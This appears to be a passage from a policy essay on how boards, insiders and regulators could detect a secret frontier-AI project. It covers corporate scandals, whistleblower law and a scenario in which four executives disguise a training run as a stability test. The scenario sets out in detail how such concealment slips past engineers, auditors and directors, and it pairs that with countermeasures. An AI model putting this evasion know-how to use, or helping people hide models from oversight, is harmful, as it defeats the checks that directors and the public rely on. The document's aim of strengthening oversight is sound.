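An objection seldom reaches anyone who is both able and willing to act. Daihatsu was the only one of these companies where an employee's report led directly to an admission. Employees of AI companies may not know of a better route than their own managers. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes three answers from an anonymous survey. One employee expected to be punished subtly, rather than fired, for using official channels. Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would break a confidentiality agreement. A third thought that telling journalists anonymously might work best for an urgent concern. Wilson and colleagues were campaigning for a new law and gave no figures, so these answers illustrate the problem but do not show how common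 it is.

A secret AI project might also be finished before anyone discovers it. It might need no more than six months, and none of the eight secrets came out in less than a year. At the 15% a year estimated for cartels, only about 8% of secrets would come out within six months. Employees at Volkswagen and Enron objected early enough, but nobody acted for years. Directors who want to catch a secret project in time should therefore concentrate on shortening the delay between an objection and a response.

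### What is different about AI

Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars on the road, but an AI developer can keep outsiders from using its models at all. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term "internal deployment" for making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep a growing number of their most capable systems in-house, possibly for as long as they use them, and warn that a company could gather power this way undetected. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use, so the warning is based on companies' incentives, not observed cases. A secret internal system would also have no patients who could report strange test results, and no customers demanding their money back, as FTX's did.

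Secrecy around a model is normal and often wise. Delaney and Acharya report that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned details of how its researchers design models. By 2025 a frontier training run cost nearly $1 billion, so a foreign government could save a great deal of money by stealing a finished model. A restricted project at an AI company therefore looks like good security.

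Many AI employees also have a large part of their wealth in their company's shares. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI gave up its power to take such equity away, but an employee who exposed a scandal could still lose money even if the employer never retaliated. If the scandal cut the value of the shares by 30%, an employee with a $2 million stake would lose $600,000.

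AI agents could replace some of the people who might object to a secret project. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May, though people still direct much of the work. A small group of researchers might eventually direct thousands of agents. A company could move junior engineers to other teams as agents took over their tasks, avoiding a wave of departures that might draw attention. Employees go home with what they know, but the company can confine an agent to its own computers, read everything it writes and erase its memory. It could also use AI systems to search staff messages for signs of a leak.

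AI agents do not yet keep secrets reliably. OpenAI's agents left thousands of edits on a public German website, where outsiders found them. Agents also produce detailed logs of their work, which would be valuable evidence if an investigator obtained them before the people in charge deleted them.

A secret AI project would in some ways be easier to detect than the corporate cases. Many employees of an AI company could recognise an unusually capable model after using it for an hour, whereas few people at Enron could understand the Raptors. Rivals constantly hire one another's researchers, reporters cover the industry closely, and a large training run leaves records of computing and spending. These advantages are greatest during training and shrink once a few people are quietly using the model.

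### A training run that looks routine

Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and 100,000 AI chips. The chief executive, the head of research and two senior researchers decide to train a model that is much better at AI research than anything the company has, and keep it to themselves. They reserve 15,000 chips for ten weeks and tell the staff that the run is a stability test for the next release. At $2 per chip per hour, the run uses about $50 million of computing on machines the company already rents. Afterwards they run the model as several thousand agents, which they describe as copies of the current in-house model.

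| Who | What they could notice | Why it might not alarm them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run the chips | A large job, its name and who started it | The company often runs large tests |
| Finance staff | Computing charged to research | The cost fits the approved budget |
| Directors | What the chief executive presents | The next release appears to be on schedule |
| External auditors | A genuine cost in the right account | The accounts contain no error |
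| Journalists | Rumours, or a researcher who leaves suddenly | Every developer has unreleased models |
| Rivals | Hints from people they hire, unusually fast progress | A good research team could explain it |
| Regulators | What the developer files | Nobody has filed anything about this model |

The engineers who run the chips are best placed to notice a secret training run disguised as a stability test. A real stability test produces a report on faults, and staff delete most of what it saves. The disguised run ends with a finished model that someone carefully copies to restricted storage. An engineer might find that odd and ask about it, but the head of research could answer that the model is sensitive and the board knows, which the engineer has no way to check.

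The company's safety testers are in a worse position, because their only clue is that nobody has asked them to test the model, and they can't notice that if they don't know the model exists. Finance staff could ask which release the spending is for, but they would probably accept the name of the next release as an answer. The auditors would have even less to go on than Enron's did, because the company's accounts would contain no false entries for them to find.

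A rival that heard about the model would gain more from copying it than from exposing it. LJM2's investors had a similar reason to keep quiet, because they were profiting from what they knew. A journalist would need a second source or a document, but only four people know the whole story.

The directors see the least, but they could uncover the project more easily than anyone else. A director could ask the chief executive for a list of the quarter's largest training runs and their purposes, and separately ask the engineers to export the same list from their own records. The stability test would appear on both. The director could then ask the safety testers for their results on each finished model, and they would have none for the secret one. These three requests take no technical knowledge, but the director has to make them without knowing that anything is wrong.

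The secret becomes harder to keep when the agents start work. Every day they use chips that other teams want, and their results have to enter the company's research. Colleagues may wonder how four people produce so much. But by that point the leaders have the model, and an investigation started then may take longer than whatever they plan to do with it.

### Would anyone believe an insider?

People who expect a leak can point to the large data centres and large sums of money such a project would need, and to the foreign intelligence services that would be watching. The stakes would also be far higher than at Volkswagen, so even a loyal employee might feel obliged to speak out. Grimes's formula for leaks gives this view some support, but mainly for groups of thousands of people.

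Others doubt that speaking out would help. An employee who announced that a company's AI was doing years of research in weeks would sound like the many people who exaggerate what AI can do. The company could say that the employee had misunderstood an ordinary unreleased model, or even let false rumours of breakthroughs circulate until nobody took the true one seriously. On this view, an insider would need proof, such as the model's output, logs of its work or extensive internal correspondence.

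The earlier cases support the doubters when an insider has to convince the general public, since Edward Snowden's documents had far more effect than Mark Klein's allegations. But an insider can instead tell a director or an official with the power to demand records. That person only needs to know which records to ask for, and the name of a training run might be enough.

The law also makes it safer for employees to report to officials than to the press. Wilson and colleagues explain that the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose trade secrets to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law, or under seal in a court filing, but not to a newspaper. Wilson and colleagues add that the results of a safety test may not be a trade secret, so an employee could often describe a danger without revealing how the model works.

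### Measures that answer particular failures

The engineers at Volkswagen and the treasurer at Enron took their complaints to executives who had approved the practice or allowed it to continue. An AI developer could instead let its staff contact an independent director without going through the chief executive. That director would need a separate budget and lawyer, since Enron's managers limited the inquiry into Sherron Watkins's complaint. The channel would also bring in many ordinary grievances, which someone competent would have to sort.

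Directors should also question working engineers without waiting for a complaint. Nobody on the Theranos board asked the laboratory director about his doubts. A director of an AI company could pick several engineers at random each quarter and ask what they were working on, who had asked for it and which large runs they had seen. The choice has to be random, or managers will supply people with prepared answers. Chief executives may resent this as a sign of distrust, and engineers may feel torn between the board and their managers. These interviews would be less awkward if they were routine from the start than if they began during a dispute.

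Outsiders need measurements the company does not control. California's regulator relied on Audi's word, and Theranos chose which machines to run its proficiency tests on. An outside evaluator who tests only the models a developer hands over could make the same mistake. The evaluator should also get a record of the largest computing jobs directly from the data centre's operator, and ask which model each job produced.

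Former employees are useful witnesses because their employer can no longer fire them, but Theranos and OpenAI both pressured theirs in other ways. Each former employee may also know only part of what happened. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees came forward after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each had observed a hazard, but they did not know about one another, so Boeing could dismiss them one at a time. A trusted outside body could collect such partial accounts and put people in touch when their accounts fit together.

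Legal protection also has to work quickly. The labour authorities took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, and three more passed before he gave his deposition. Wilson and colleagues want a whistleblower to be able to go to a federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided within 180 days, but a secret AI project might be over by then.

Even a court that acts quickly may struggle to establish why someone lost a job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper with Wilson, treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing staff, but outsiders cannot tell which account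 is true. The paper is right that other employees may draw a lesson from the dismissal either way.

Finally, a company should keep records that the people they concern cannot secretly delete. Volkswagen's staff deleted documents and Theranos decommissioned its database, but witnesses could not alter FTX's code history. A developer could store copies of its training records and agent logs with an outside custodian and require someone independent of the research leadership to approve any deletion. Company lawyers will dislike this because the records can also help people who sue for other reasons.

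Stix and colleagues propose that developers write rules on who may use a powerful in-house model and for what purpose. A technical team would monitor the model's use, and an oversight board would supervise decisions about it. Before using a model internally, the company would write a document on the model's abilities and safeguards and share the document with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The proposal draws on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, under which governments restrict what a laboratory may do long before it has a product to sell.

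The proposal mainly addresses AI systems that escape control and companies that misuse AI, and the companies themselves would carry it out. Leaders hiding a project would not tell the oversight team about it. An internal auditor reportedly helped keep Olympus's losses hidden, and Uber's security chief arranged the cover-up of its breach. An oversight team would be more useful if independent directors hired its members, set their pay and heard from them without management in the room.

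### False alarms and the case for compartments

Secret projects are presumably rare, so most suspicions will be wrong. Suppose that one of a developer's 1,000 large computing jobs in a year belongs to a secret project. A check that flags 90% of such jobs, and wrongly flags 2% of the others, will raise about 20 false alarms and at most one real one. This is tolerable if a short conversation can settle each alarm. If each alarm leads to lawyers and suspended staff, researchers will hate the check and managers will drop it.

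Compartmentalization is a harder problem, because it also protects models from theft. Giving hundreds of people access in the hope that one of them will object would be reckless if a spy could be among them. Delaney and Acharya support strict security, including clearances for key staff, but also want the government to know more about companies' most capable internal systems. They suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models before release, start testing them earlier.

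Preventing theft and informing the board conflict less than they seem to, because a thief wants the model or the method for training it, while a director mainly needs to know that the project exists, who approved it, how much computing it uses and who may use the result. A company can restrict the model and the methods to a few people and still let independent directors and an outside evaluator read a complete register of projects. Rivals could learn from a leaked register what the company is training, but that would be a much smaller loss than a stolen model.

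### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026 and covers models that a company uses only in-house. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's own work with a frontier model, including its use, will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from internal use.

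The public will not see these summaries because the act exempts them from public records requests, as CalMatters explains. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to the bill made the internal-use assessments confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the scenario, the computing alone cost fifty times as much. The duty to report is also of little use against deliberate concealment, since leaders who hide a model from their own directors are unlikely to send the state a summary of its risks.

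The act's whistleblower protections cover only some employees and some kinds of report. Morrison Foerster (2025) says a covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Finance staff and the engineers who run the chips would probably fall outside this group. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use to report a violation of the law.

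Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong a word, because safety staff did gain real protection. But keeping a project from the board is not in itself a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, so an employee who could prove only the concealment might have no claim under it.

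New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Wilson and colleagues cite New York as a state that already protects employees who report a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, even if they do not identify an illegal act. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers former workers and contractors, and it protects some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities have failed to act on a report. The EU's AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

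No federal law in the United States specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The committee responsible for the House version had not begun to amend it by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

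The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who take information to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement or members of Congress, but it would not pay them rewards (US Congress, 2025). It would bar employers from punishing them, even after they leave, including by blacklisting them. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to go further by banning agreements that discourage reporting and by protecting public disclosures when other channels fail or the danger is imminent. Protecting public disclosures would help an insider whose report had led to no action, but it would also allow more sensitive material to become public by mistake.

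Other bills in Congress differ in whether they would cover an in-house model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it applies to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore not cover a model that four people kept to themselves.

The FRONTIER Act may come closer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The model in the scenario would be such a system. But the draft was unfinished, and Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to it. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident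 reporting, so its final wording matters for state measures such as the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Under it, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would override some state laws, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules that it and its competitors must follow. Still, an evaluator with a legal duty to report to the government is harder for a chief executive to silence than one who answers only to the company.

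### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check those controls, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again. An independent board committee receives reports from the team and the auditor.

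This would give directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which the boards of Theranos and Volkswagen needed. But the accord names no common auditor or method of testing, and leaves the companies to work out standards together. An auditor could confirm that a developer's controls work on every model the auditor knows about and never learn of a hidden one. Arthur Andersen's record at Enron is also a reason to worry about auditors whom the company chooses and pays.

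Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, might see more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to accepting them. ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Someone who spends months in the building can get to know engineers, hear about projects that are missing from the official list and return to a question after an unconvincing answer. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the company set their scope. To do better, embedded evaluators would need to choose their own questions, speak to staff alone and have a direct line to the independent directors. An evaluator who found an unexplained training run and reported it only to the chief executive would repeat what Volkswagen's engineers did in 2006.
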